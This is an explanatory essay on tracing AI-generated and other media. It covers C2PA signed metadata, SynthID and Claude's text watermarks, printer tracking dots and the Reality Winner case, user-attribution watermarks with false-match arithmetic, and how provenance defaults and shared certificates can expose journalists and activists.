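# Privacy and accountability in tracing AI-generated content

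## How content records its origin, and what tracing can reveal

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how someone made or changed it. For a photograph, it might include the camera model, the time of capture and a list of edits. For an AI-generated image, it might include the model and the provider (the company that runs the generative system). Guessing provenance from the content alone works badly. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking for AI output, that OpenAI withdrew its own detector of AI-written text because of its low accuracy. Alternatively, the camera or AI system can leave a record when it creates the content, and a verifier (anyone who checks the content's origin) can look for that record later.

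A record of a file's origin can contain more information than a verifier needs. A serial number, signature or time stamp may reveal who made the file, or link it to other files that the person wanted to keep separate.

### Signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Metadata is data that describes a file and usually accompanies it. Anyone can edit ordinary photo metadata, so the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, publishes an open standard for cryptographically signed metadata, which users see under the name Content Credentials. The signed C2PA record attached to a file is called its manifest, and each statement in the manifest, such as an editing step, a location, or a name, is called an assertion.

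The seal uses a hash, a digital signature and a certificate. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing a single pixel gives a different string. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone can check with the matching public key. A certificate, which a body called the issuer provides, ties that public key to a device, program or person. The signer hashes the image, puts the hash and the assertions into the manifest, and signs the manifest. The verifier recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and decides whether to trust the certificate.

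Checking an image made with OpenAI's tools can reveal the signing company, the model, and the time of generation to the second, according to *Content provenance*, an OpenAI documentation page for developers. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that a valid manifest does not mean the content is true. The manifest shows who signed the content and that nothing has changed since. It is also easy to lose, because screenshots don't preserve it and some social media sites remove it on upload.

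A watermark is embedded in the content itself. An encoder makes small changes to the pixels or sound, and a detector later finds the pattern using a detection key, which may be secret or public. *PVMark* (2025), a paper on watermarks for language models, distinguishes "zero-bit" watermarks, which show only that a watermark is present, from "multi-bit" ones, which carry a message, or payload. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark, to its images alongside the C2PA manifest (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Audio followed in July. The watermark can survive a screenshot but holds far less detail than a manifest. Detection is also statistical, so a detector will sometimes miss a real watermark or report one that isn't there.

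In fingerprint lookup, a service computes a hash of the content and compares it with a database of stored hashes, without adding anything to the file. Most such services use a "soft" hash, which changes little or not at all when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses this method to find copies of known child sexual abuse images. AI providers can also search their own output. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) mentions internal reverse-image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, a video product the company closed in April 2026. But Zhao and colleagues count privacy among the drawbacks of keeping a database of everything a model produces, since it could expose private exchanges with the model.

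A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In *PVMark*, the owner of a watermark uses one to prove that it ran the detector correctly while keeping its detection key secret. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) applies the idea to images. The generator proves that it followed the embedding rule under its own secret key, and any outsider can check the proof without learning the key.

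### Four questions a check might answer

People often conflate four questions under the word "tracing": whether AI made the content, which system made it, which account requested it, and which person was using that account. A good answer to one may be useless for the next. For example, a provider may know which account generated an image but have only a throwaway e-mail address for it, or a family may share one subscription.

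If OpenAI's tool finds a supported signal in a file, that is good evidence that OpenAI's systems produced or processed it. If the tool finds none, users learn little about where the file came from. It may have come from another company's model or from an older OpenAI model that left no mark, or it may have lost its signals after it was made. OpenAI tells users not to treat "not detected" as proof of human authorship.

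At least one large provider already runs a public check that works without naming a customer. The sample result for a manifest lists the signing company, model and time, while the sample result for a detected SynthID watermark leaves the model and time blank. In its documentation, the provider tells users not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from either result.

For most public uses, it is enough to know whether a model produced the content. An editor deciding whether to print a picture of an explosion wants to know whether it came from a camera or a model, and learning the account number wouldn't change the decision. Exceptions aren't rare, though. Someone who receives a video statement from a ministry wants to know that the ministry published it, and a photographer may want her name on her work. In such cases, the source's identity is what needs verifying, and the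 source normally volunteers it.

Accountability for abuse depends on identifying the person responsible. If a pupil finds a fake nude image of herself circulating at school, learning which system made it may help her get the provider to act, but it won't tell her who did it. To find that out, she or the police need user attribution, which means tracing content to the account that generated it and then to a person. Watermarks have served similar ends for decades. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, describes how Hollywood studios mark each copy of a film so that they can trace a leak to a specific copy and whoever received it. Marks in cinema screenings can lead investigators to the theatre where someone filmed the screen, and even to the seat and the time.

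### Who can learn something, and what counts as learning it

What a record gives away depends on who is looking. Five parties matter.

| Party | Position | What it may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Checks a file | Whatever the manifest, detector or lookup service returns |
| Issuer | Hands out signing certificates | Who holds which certificate |
| Provider | Runs the generative system | Accounts, prompts, outputs and times, as far as it logs them |
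| Bystander | Comes across the file with no part in the check, such as an employer, a stalker or a hobbyist | Anything readable without a secret key |
| State | Can ask or compel the others | Potentially all that the others hold |

A design can hide information from one party and still reveal it to another. OpenAI's check gives the verifier no information about the account, but it doesn't limit what OpenAI keeps in its own logs.

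Tracing can expose people in two ways. Identification attaches a name to a file. Linkability is the ability to tell that two files come from the same person or device, even if neither is named, and it often leads to identification. For example, if a cartoonist publishes fifty anonymous drawings and one holiday photo under her own name, all signed with the same key, the drawings' manifests don't contain her name, but anyone who matches the key to the photo can tell that she signed them.

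A watermark can link a user's files without anyone intending it. Young and colleagues note that watermarks usually carry at least a reference number for retrieving a stored record. If that number stayed the same for each user, anyone who could read it could link everything that user makes, whereas a different number for each file would not show that two files came from the same user.

### The dots on colour laser prints

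Colour laser printers have been adding hidden dots that record a page's origin for about forty years. In Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades*, retired Xerox researcher Peter Crean says that Fuji-Xerox, Xerox's partner in Japan, began programming printers to add the dots in the mid-1980s, when Japan had a serious counterfeiting problem. Xerox accepted the feature because the machines came with it, though no American law required it. Crean says some countries would have refused to import the printers without a way to find people who used them to print money. Xerox told its sales staff not to mention the feature unless a customer asked, and then to confirm it.

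The tracking dots are yellow, less than a millimetre across, and nearly invisible on white paper under white light. Under blue light they look black. The *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, explains the code used by one Xerox line. The printer repeats a grid of 15 columns by 8 rows across each colour page. The top row and left column are only for detecting reading errors, which leaves 14 columns of 7 dot positions, or 98 bits. Each column is a binary number whose rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The columns give the date, the time and the printer's serial number, and each serial number column holds two digits.

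If a printer's serial number is 00654321, one column has to hold 65, so the printer puts one dot in the 64 row and another in the 1 row. Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so it adds a third in the top row. A reader who counts an even number knows there is an error.

Xerox had indicated that only the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, could read the dots in its printouts. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that a small team decoded them in 2005. EFF asked its supporters to send in test pages, and Seth Schoen, Robert Lee, Patrick Murphy and Joel Alwen compared the patterns to see which dots changed and which stayed the same. They also printed samples at copy shops. After a volunteer noticed that the dots represented binary numbers, the team worked out the rest of the code, and EFF put a decoder online for anyone to use.

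Printer tracking dots were protected only by the secrecy of their format, with no secret key. Once the format became public, anyone with a magnifying glass could decode the dots, as Xerox had said the Secret Service could, on pages already printed as well as new ones. The Secret Service said it used the information only against counterfeiters. EFF replied that no law required the government to limit its use in that way.

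The tracking dots on a printed page contain the printer's serial number but no name, so identifying the owner requires a second record that matches the number to a person or organization, such as a sales ledger or an office inventory. Anyone who can read the dots can still tell that two leaflets with the same serial number came from the same printer, without knowing who owns it.

TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes a study of 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, in which Timo Richter and Stephan Escher found previously undescribed pattern types. They also released a tool that scrambles the dots. The tool may not work against newer machines. Documents that EFF obtained suggest a second generation of marking that slightly shifts the dots a printer would print anyway, and Schoen told Quartz that his group had never detected it.

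The affidavit for Reality Winner's arrest does not mention the dots, although the best-known story about them is that they sent her to prison. Winner was a contractor with a Top Secret clearance at a US government facility in Georgia. In May 2017 she printed a classified National Security Agency (NSA) report on Russian hacking around the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), the affidavit by FBI agent Justin Garrick, describes how investigators found her. The Intercept contacted the NSA on 30 May and supplied a copy of the report. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. An internal audit showed that six people had printed the report, and their desk computers showed that only Winner had been in e-mail contact with the news site. On 3 June she admitted to Garrick that she had taken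 the report and mailed it.

The dots were on the page nonetheless. After The Intercept published the scan on 5 June, the security blogger Robert Graham inverted its colours and ran the pattern through EFF's decoder. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tech sleuths cracked the mysterious code* (2017) reports that he got printer model 54, serial number 29535218, and a date and time of 9 May 2017, 6:20 a.m. Others, including The Washington Post, got the same result, and the date matches the one in Garrick's affidavit.

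So the published scan revealed the printer and the minute the document was printed, but no public evidence shows that investigators used either detail. EFF, which had every reason to play up the story, said that same month that the dots quite possibly played no role, and Quartz judged that the government probably didn't need them. The opposite account has persisted anyway. A year later, TU Dresden's announcement said that Winner was "reportedly" identified and convicted because of the dots.

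It is still unknown whether anyone at the agency examined the pages under a blue light. Garrick doesn't mention it in his affidavit, but he states that the affidavit contains only enough to show probable cause, not everything he knew. The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) warned readers that the government's papers contained unproven assertions and speculation. Winner took a plea deal and left prison in 2021, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that a non-disclosure agreement still binds her.

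According to Garrick, though, an ordinary print log narrowed the suspects to six and an e-mail record then singled her out, so she would have been identified even if the printer had left no dots.

### The argument for telling the verifier less

The hope behind privacy-preserving provenance is that the public can have its check without the exposure. Put as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Tracking needs a link from content to a person, or between one piece of content and another.
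2. Verification can do without that link.
3. A system can give a verifier only the answer it needs.
4. No other party or data restores the link.

If all four hold, anyone can check where a file came from, and nobody can use the file or the check to find or track its maker.

The first is close to a definition, but "link" has to cover more than names and account numbers. OpenAI's public result includes the time, to the second, when a model produced an image. That time identifies nobody on its own, but combined with a log of requests, it could narrow down who requested the image.

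The second premise holds for the first two of the four questions, whether AI made a file and which system made it. It fails when the verifier is checking identity, and it was never meant to cover the search for an abuser.

The third claim is about engineering. An ordinary signed manifest doesn't satisfy it very well, because anyone who checks the signature sees the certificate behind it, and a certificate used on two files links them. Zero-knowledge proofs come closer, but Ko and Kim project that each 2.81-megabyte proof would take 17 seconds to issue. They also warn that stronger verification tools may themselves make media more traceable. How much a check reveals also depends on what the system publishes alongside the proof.

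The fourth premise looks the weakest, and designers of verification tools don't control whether it holds. Providers keep logs, people send e-mails from work, and a photograph may show the street outside the photographer's window. When this premise fails, limiting the verifier still helps somewhat, because a stalker with a copy of the file learns less than he otherwise would. But it does little against a state that can demand the provider's records.

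Not everyone wants the fourth premise to hold. A system that made it impossible to trace content to its maker would protect the pupil's harasser as well as the cartoonist, so the pupil could fairly object to it. She needs someone to be able to restore the link between content and maker, while the cartoonist needs to know who can do so and what they must show first.

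## Watermarks that point to a user account

A provider's logs may help the pupil trace the fake picture to an account, but the picture's watermark can also contain that link. A presence-only watermark can't, because every customer's output gets the same kind of mark, but a watermark with a payload can identify a model version, a business customer or a single account. Thirty bits are enough to give each of a billion accounts its own number, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. A provider whose watermark already carries a payload therefore needs little extra room to identify the user as well as the system.

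### From a picture to an account

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, describe their work as the first systematic study of user attribution by watermark. The procedure runs as follows:

1. When someone registers, the provider assigns her a string of bits (64 in most of the tests) and stores it.
2. Whenever she generates an image, an encoder hides her string in it.
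3. Given an image of unknown origin, a decoder reads out 64 bits. It does this for any image, marked or not.
4. The provider compares those bits with every stored string. If the closest one agrees in at least 90% of positions, the provider attributes the image to that user. Otherwise it reports no match.

For 64 bits, the 90% threshold means that up to six bits can be wrong.

If two users have similar strings, a few decoding errors can turn one into the other, so the provider tries to give each new user a string far from all the existing ones. Finding the best such string takes too much computation when there are many users. An approximate search took 24 milliseconds per user. Among 100,000 users, the most similar pair of strings it produced agreed in 73% of positions, compared with 88% when the strings were random.

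With 100,000 users and unaltered images, attribution was correct more than 94% of the time even for the user with the lowest accuracy, and fewer than one user in a thousand fell below 98%. JPEG compression had little effect until the quality setting dropped below 40, where the images themselves deteriorated. The scheme failed against an attacker with the decoder, who could remove the watermark without visibly damaging the image. Attribution was more fragile for text than for images. An automatic paraphraser brought it close to zero unless the decoder had been trained on paraphrased text. Longer strings were also a problem for HiDDeN, one of the watermarks tested. At 80 bits, the decoder got only 84% of bits right for the 1% of users with the lowest accuracy, below the threshold for a match.

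Almost none of the 1,000 unmarked images in the test matched a user. That is encouraging, but 1,000 images are too few to measure an error rate of one in a million, and a large service would check far more than a million images.

### How often chance names an innocent user

Suppose each user has a random string of n bits, and the provider accepts a match with up to t wrong bits. Someone submits an unmarked photograph. The decoder returns n bits anyway, and each one has an even chance of agreeing with the corresponding bit of any given user's string. The probability that the photograph matches that user is

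p = [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,t)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits are wrong. For 64 bits with 10 wrong bits allowed, the top of the fraction is about 184 billion and the bottom about 18 billion billion. So p is about 1 in 100 million.

A false-match rate of 1 in 100 million per account is safe for checking a single suspect, but the provider compares the photograph with every account it has. With a billion users, about ten will match by chance, and the probability that nobody matches is roughly 1 in 22,000, so almost every unmarked photograph would be falsely matched to at least one user.

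| Payload | Wrong bits allowed | Chance of matching one given user | Expected matches among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| 64 bits | 6 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0045 |
| 136 bits | 21 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.000000034 |
| 136 bits | 10 | 5.3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The second row shows the threshold that Jiang and colleagues used. With a billion users, about one in 220 unmarked images would still be matched to a user, so a platform that checked a million unmarked images a day would wrongly attribute about 4,500 of them.

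A stricter threshold also misses more genuine marks. If compression flips each bit with 10% probability, allowing ten errors in 64 bits recovers 95% of real marks, while allowing six recovers only 54%. A longer payload can reduce both missed marks and false matches. Allowing 21 errors in 136 bits, about the same share as ten in 64, would recover around 98% of real marks, and the chance that an unmarked image matches any of a billion users would be about 1 in 30 million.

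The calculation assumes that the provider draws the strings at random, independently of one another and of the image. The decoder's output need not be random, because each bit of a random string has an even chance of matching it. Real decoders are biased. Jiang and colleagues found that on unmarked images, some positions came out as 1 much more often than others. This bias doesn't change the average number of false matches across all users, but a user whose string resembles the decoder's usual output for unmarked images could be matched repeatedly.

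If the users' strings aren't random, the bias can also raise the total chance of a false match. Jiang and colleagues give a worst-case bound for 100 million users, assuming every decoded bit has a 55% chance of agreeing with every user's string. An unmarked image then has up to a 6% chance of matching someone, though they consider this bound loose. If each bit's chance of agreeing is 50%, the same calculation gives 0.045%.

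The easiest way to reduce false accusations is to check the image against fewer accounts. If other evidence, such as IP addresses, has already narrowed the search to 1,000 accounts, an unmarked image has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any of them, even under the lenient 64-bit rule. A match found by searching the whole customer base is much weaker evidence than the same match with someone who was already a suspect.

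### When the image has been edited

Recent work suggests that editing is a bigger practical problem than compression. *TRACEMARK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three published 100-bit watermarks with 100 registered users. All three identified users almost perfectly before any editing, but after a pass through the AI image editor sd-turbo, accuracy fell to 44% for the best watermark and 1% for the worst.

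The amount of visible change doesn't explain this. Two other editors altered images by nearly the same amount, yet the RoSteALS watermark had 97.5% accuracy on the first and 24.9% on the second, while VINE-R had 53% on the first and 92% on the second. Each watermark did better on the editor that shared its model family, although the comparison doesn't prove that this was the cause.

The same study gives a rough formula for the identifying information left after editing. If editing flips a share p of the bits in a k-bit mark, the mark can still carry about k × [1 − H(p)] bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) measures the uncertainty that the errors add. A 100-bit mark with a quarter of its bits flipped has about 19 usable bits. That is more than enough to distinguish 100 users, which takes fewer than seven bits, but too few to distinguish a billion, which takes 30.

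The team's own system trains the watermark and its detector together, with the editor in the training loop, and identifies the right user among 500 about 87.5% of the time. About one attribution in eight is wrong, even though the test images came from the same pool as the training data and the editor was known in advance. The system also always picks the closest user, even for an image with no watermark. Wu and colleagues say a real deployment would need a rule for rejecting unmarked images and unknown users, which they did not test. An attribution from this system would be a poor basis for suspending an account, and especially for an arrest.

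### Tracing text

Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, use the example of a chatbot that runs romance scams. The victim won't check for watermarks, and if one platform bans the bot, the scammer moves to another. If the model's provider could trace the messages to a user account, it could cut the scammer off.

The simplest design gives each user a separate secret key, but checking a text means trying every key, which is too slow for a service with 180 million users. Cohen and colleagues instead give each bit of the user's number a pair of keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The generator marks the text with one key from each pair, and the detector recovers the number by finding which of the keys were used. For 180 million users, 28 pairs are enough, so the detector tries 56 keys.

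Users might also collude by splicing together text from several accounts. Cohen and colleagues address this with fingerprinting codes, which can also be used to trace leaked films. If reviewers mix scenes from their own copies of a film, the studio can still identify at least one of them without implicating an innocent reviewer. The amount of text needed to trace a colluder grows a little faster than the square of the number of colluders. A short excerpt is enough to detect the basic mark, but identifying a user requires a longer one.

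*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that for watermarks that leave the model's word statistics intact, the minimum text length needed to identify one user among N is about log N / h tokens, where h is the average unpredictability of each token (a word or part of a word). If each token carries one bit of unpredictability, singling out one of a billion users takes about 30 tokens. Keeping the total chance of implicating any innocent user below one in a million takes about 20 more. Fifty tokens is only a couple of sentences, but the result assumes that nobody has edited the text. It is still unknown whether the same rate is possible for edited text.

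Li and colleagues also prove that there is a range of lengths at which a text is demonstrably machine-made but no method can reliably identify whose it is. *PURA* (2026), which describes a payload watermark for text, acknowledges a similar limit in practice. When text is short or heavily rewritten, the surviving bits may only narrow the list of candidates. A shortlist is useful to an investigator, but it intrudes on the innocent people it includes without establishing who generated the text.

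### What SynthID's payload does and doesn't show

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has used its image watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames. SynthID-O, a variant for outside partners, carries 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. The decoder recovered 99.6% of the bits on average across 30 kinds of alteration, such as cropping, filters and compression. Under the harshest combinations it recovered 89%, leaving about 14 of the 136 bits wrong, few enough for the 21-error rule in the table to tolerate.

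The online essay *Spymarks, not Watermarks* (brand, 2026) coins "spymark" for a hidden signal that makes someone's work traceable without their knowledge or consent. It argues that 136 bits could hold a 64-bit database identifier and leave 72 bits for error correction, and that the identifier could lead to a user's name, IP addresses and date of birth.

The arithmetic is right, and even 30 bits would be enough, but it shows only that SynthID-O has room for a user number. Gowal and colleagues say the payload helps the system serve different models, users and deployments, and that when Google sells watermarking as a service, payloads have to distinguish between the customers. Those customers are companies, though the paper also discusses an academic design in which each user has a numeric identifier. It doesn't say that Google writes account numbers into anyone's images, or promise that Google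 never will.

Better evidence would be a set of decoded payloads that stayed the same for each account and differed between accounts, or a court record in which investigators got a name from a payload. The essay offers neither, but its warning about the future is still reasonable, because a provider that controls both the encoder and the meaning of the bits could start adding user numbers without visibly changing the pictures.

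### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, chose the opposite design for text. It published *How Claude's text watermark works* in August 2026, as it prepared to meet an EU marking requirement. The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

A language model writes one token at a time, and often several tokens would fit. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are plausible, and the model normally uses a random number to choose. A watermarked model instead computes that number from a secret key and the previous few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can recompute which tokens the watermark would have favoured at each point and count how often the text uses them.

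*Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), a guide from the online publisher Every, illustrates the count with a paragraph that has eight replaceable words, seven of which match the key in the marked version. If each word had an even chance of matching, an unmarked text would match at least seven by luck about once in 28 tries, so the mark is weak evidence in short passages. At the same match rate over 80 such words, the odds would be about 1 in 600 billion. The mark is also sparse in code and factual answers, where often only one token is right, and in proofread text, where most of the words are the human's own.

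Anthropic describes a single key for Claude's output and says that nothing in the watermark or the key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organization or a chat. If so, finding the mark in two documents shows that Claude was probably involved in both, but not whether the same person was. The mark also doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. This design doesn't help the scam victim, because there is no account number to recover.

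### What an outsider can confirm

Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test for the mark. Checking the promise about users is even harder.

If a company made the same promise but secretly gave each account its own key, its text would read no differently. In the schemes that Li and colleagues analyse, every user has a separate key, and anyone without the keys sees only the model's ordinary word statistics. Access to a detector, which Anthropic currently limits to approved organizations, wouldn't settle whether accounts have separate keys either, because a detector could try many keys and return a plain "yes" whichever one fitted.

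A tester might be able to catch some violations. In Claude's design, the key and the preceding words determine each word choice, so a tester could have the model continue the same words thousands of times and look for a consistent preference. With only one key, every account should show the same preferences, so a reliable difference between two accounts would be evidence of separate keys if the tester had ruled out differences in model version and settings. Anthropic has not published its exact production settings, as Every notes, so the tester would have to guess how many words to hold fixed.

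Even if every tested account showed the same preferences, this would be little evidence about untested accounts, or about any account next month. The test would fail completely against Cohen and colleagues' scheme, because its marked output is computationally indistinguishable from unmarked output, however many questions the tester asks. To confirm the promise, someone would need to inspect Anthropic's key handling and generation code, or Anthropic would have to publish a cryptographic proof that it uses one key for everybody. For now, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for it. The promise also covers only the watermark, not the company's own logs.

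### Framing someone with a mark

A forger can use a presence-only watermark to make a real photograph look AI-generated or to blame a company for a harmful image. A watermark that points to a user account gives attackers another reason to forge it, because they can use it to blame a particular person.

If a watermark adds the same pattern to every picture, one way for an attacker to forge it is to average many marked pictures until their contents blur together and the pattern remains, then add the pattern to an image of his own. User-specific marks make it easier to target a particular person, because someone who posts many AI images publicly supplies the samples herself. Jiang and colleagues report that the attack works against several watermarks whose pattern doesn't depend on the picture, but failed on all 1,000 test images against three that adapt the pattern to the picture. They also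 say that forgery is easy for an attacker with full access to the watermarking system, though they consider such access unlikely.

Designers have responded by tying the mark more closely to the content. *MetaSeal* (2025) uses a cryptographic watermark that depends on the image, so a mark copied from one picture shouldn't verify on another. Gowal and colleagues train SynthID's encoder with a similar aim, and suggest also checking that the image matches a stored fingerprint of one the service generated. That second check would stop many forgeries, but the provider would have to keep a database of its users' output, which creates privacy risks.

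A genuine watermark can also be used to frame someone. Suppose the cartoonist generates a harmless picture of a neighbour, and someone else downloads it and uses another company's tool to turn it into a sexual image. If her watermark survives the edit, the new image points to her account. A more robust watermark makes this more likely. Wu and colleagues say their system identifies the user who requested an edit, but doesn't establish authorship and can't reconstruct a chain of editors. Tying the watermark strictly to the content would help prevent this kind of framing, but the watermark would then break whenever the content changed, making it useless for tracing altered copies.

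Someone with a stolen password can also implicate the account's owner, since images made from her account carry her real mark. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a payload watermark that could carry user identifiers, advises against treating detection as the only evidence in high-stakes cases. An investigator with a match would still need the provider's record of the original request to see whether the account made that picture and who was logged in at the time.

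## Signed metadata that names people or links their files

A watermark can hold perhaps a hundred bits, so its designer has to choose what to include, but a C2PA manifest has no such limit. It can contain a map position, a lens model, every crop and colour change, and the verified name of the person who made those changes. Anyone with the file can read all of it without a secret key.

### From the shutter to the label

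Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a demonstration with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera does four things:

1. It writes assertions, such as the time, the map position and the camera model, along with a hash of the image.
2. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a checksum (a short hash) for each one.
3. It signs the claim, which produces the claim signature, and attaches its certificate.
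4. It bundles everything into a manifest, which it stores in the image file or in an outside database called a manifest repository.

The camera signs only the claim, which C2PA defines as a "tamper-evident" structure. This also protects the assertions, because an altered assertion no longer matches its checksum, and changing the checksum to match would invalidate the signature.

At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, her software records the change and preserves the earlier provenance, so the file now has two manifests, the camera's and the editor's. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* describes a demonstration of Premiere, Adobe's video-editing software, which adds the credentials from every source file to the exported video. A film cut from forty credentialed clips would therefore carry the records of all forty.

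A reader who clicks the "cr" icon on the published picture sees only a summary of the metadata in the file. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a September 2025 review by the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, stresses that any system in the chain can read every unredacted detail. A photographer who checks only the summary could miss a location that is still in the file.

| Part of the manifest | What it may contain | What it can identify | Can someone redact it? |
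|---|---|---|---|
| Capture metadata | Latitude, longitude, altitude, date, time | Place, and through it a person | Yes |
| Device metadata | Camera and lens model, sometimes a device identifier | Device | Yes |
| Depth map | Distance from the camera to each point in the scene | Place | Yes |
| Actions | Crops, colour changes, deletions, publication | Person or device, through working habits | No |
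| Identity assertion | Name, social media account, digital wallet | Person | Yes |
| Signing certificate | The signer's public key and details | Device, product or organization | No, because it isn't an assertion |

### A separate assertion for names

Early versions of the standard had assertions for "identified humans". Version 2.0, from January 2024, removed them, which its drafters called a "philosophical change", according to the World Privacy Forum. Certificates on C2PA's own trust list now go to hardware and software, so the signature on the demonstration picture is the camera's, and the core record doesn't have to mention the photographer.

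Some people want to be named, though. Artists want credit, and some news outlets consider the identity of the publisher or creator the most important signal in the manifest. A month after C2PA dropped identity, a new body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), formed partly to take it over. The vendor's signature covers how the file was made. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) specifies an extra assertion about who made it, which lets someone prove that they control a digital identity and state their role in making the file.

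An intermediary called an identity claims aggregator can check a person's proof of identity. The photographer might show it that she controls a social media account, and a verification company might confirm her driving licence. The aggregator keeps the verified claims available. Whenever she makes a file, the aggregator issues a credential for that file alone, which lists her verified identities and when they were validated.

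Tying the credential to one file stops a thief from moving her name onto another picture, a threat that CAWG lists in its specification. This protects her if someone tries to blame her for an illegal image. It also makes an accidental disclosure hard to deny, because a third party has signed a confirmation of her name, whereas anyone can type a name into the author field of an ordinary photo. The aggregator could also log when she makes files, which adds another party that might have to answer a court order.

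### How a default becomes disclosure

The identity assertion is optional in the standard, but whether it is optional in practice depends on the software that writes it. The best illustration is *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a July 2026 study by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with people who film abuses. The criticism comes from within C2PA, because WITNESS is a member and helped to assess the standard's harms.

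Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes at length a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her foreign distributors require it. During installation she enters her name, e-mail address and country. By default, the software uses the CAWG assertion to attach these details to every file she exports. The switch to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened.

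For most of the year the default does no harm, because her films carry her name anyway. Then she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organizing without official recognition, and decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organization abroad. She exports it as usual, so the signed metadata includes her name.

Nobody attacks her in this story, and she never uses AI. The software maker ignores C2PA's advice on consent, but that advice isn't binding. C2PA acknowledges in its harms assessment that a tool may add sensitive information automatically, and that a tool that complies with the specification may hide this from the user.

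The filmmaker is fictional. Premiere does have a feature that lets users add their identity to a file, but the demonstration presented it as optional. Disclosure would become routine if such a feature were on by default, and companies often change defaults. In its table of potential harms, C2PA's task force rates inadvertent disclosure "high" for both severity and likelihood (C2PA, 2024). Those ratings reflect its members' judgment after consulting outside groups, not a count of incidents.

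### One certificate on many files

Even if the filmmaker finds the switch and turns it off, her files still carry a signing certificate. Anyone can match files that share a certificate, just as the cartoonist's holiday photo could be linked to her drawings.

If two files are signed with the same key, how much the match reveals depends on how many people share that key. If a software company signs every export on its own server with one key, a match shows only that both files passed through its product. If each camera has its own key and certificate, a match points to one camera, and most cameras have one or two regular users. An observer can download pictures from a dozen websites, extract the certificates, and group the files by public key without breaking any encryption or asking the issuer for anything.

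Sharing a certificate among many users helps only if many of them are active where and when the footage is recorded. Another WITNESS scenario involves a human rights organization that documents war crimes and carefully keeps its field staff anonymous. In safer regions, it signs its material under its own name, so its public archive shows which tool it uses. Its footage from the conflict zone has no name attached but carries the same tool signature. Services that index manifests make the signature searchable, so a state can compare the two collections and guess the source. If 50,000 people use the tool worldwide but only twelve of them were in the conflict zone that month, the signature hides the organization among just those twelve, and everyone knows which of them had staff in the area.

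Even if a device uses a new certificate for each photo, the rest of the manifest may link the photos to that device. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the security of C2PA and its implementations. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026), which compares that analysis with the research behind the WITNESS study, reports that Golaszewski and colleagues could link separate images to one device even when every photo had its own certificate. The version of the editing tool and the order of the editing steps stayed consistent enough to match. This is a problem for C2PA because it records editing steps in the actions assertions, which nobody may redact.

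WITNESS worries about profiles that grow over many years, but Golaszewski and colleagues showed that signed files can stop validating within a year even if nobody changes them. McCollum suggests that this limits how far back a reliable automated profile could reach. The limit is probably weaker than it sounds, because someone who wants to map a photographer's movements can read the coordinates in a manifest whether or not it still validates, and can save the validation results while the file still passes. Expiry would matter more to a prosecutor who had to prove in court that the record was authentic.

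### Seven scenarios and their real counterparts

WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), an account of the study's launch in Geneva, says that about thirty experts reviewed the study. Jacobo Castellanos, the lead author, also wrote a companion paper with the technical analysis. The study works through seven adversarial scenarios and sorts the problems into regulatory misuse, "architectural capture" and implementation failures. The people in the scenarios are invented, and this method can show that a chain of events is possible under the existing rules but not how often it happens.

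Besides the filmmaker and the human rights organization, Techdirt describes three of them:

- A government passes a law against disinformation and then uses the provenance it requires to find a reporter who exposed official misconduct.
- A local newsroom lets a foreign partner publish an investigation in order to hide its own part, and the credentials reveal it.
- An anonymous video producer tries to protect his identity, and provenance requirements expose him anyway.

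*When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) mentions another case, in which someone is denied a role verifying online content because the government considers them ideologically unsuitable.

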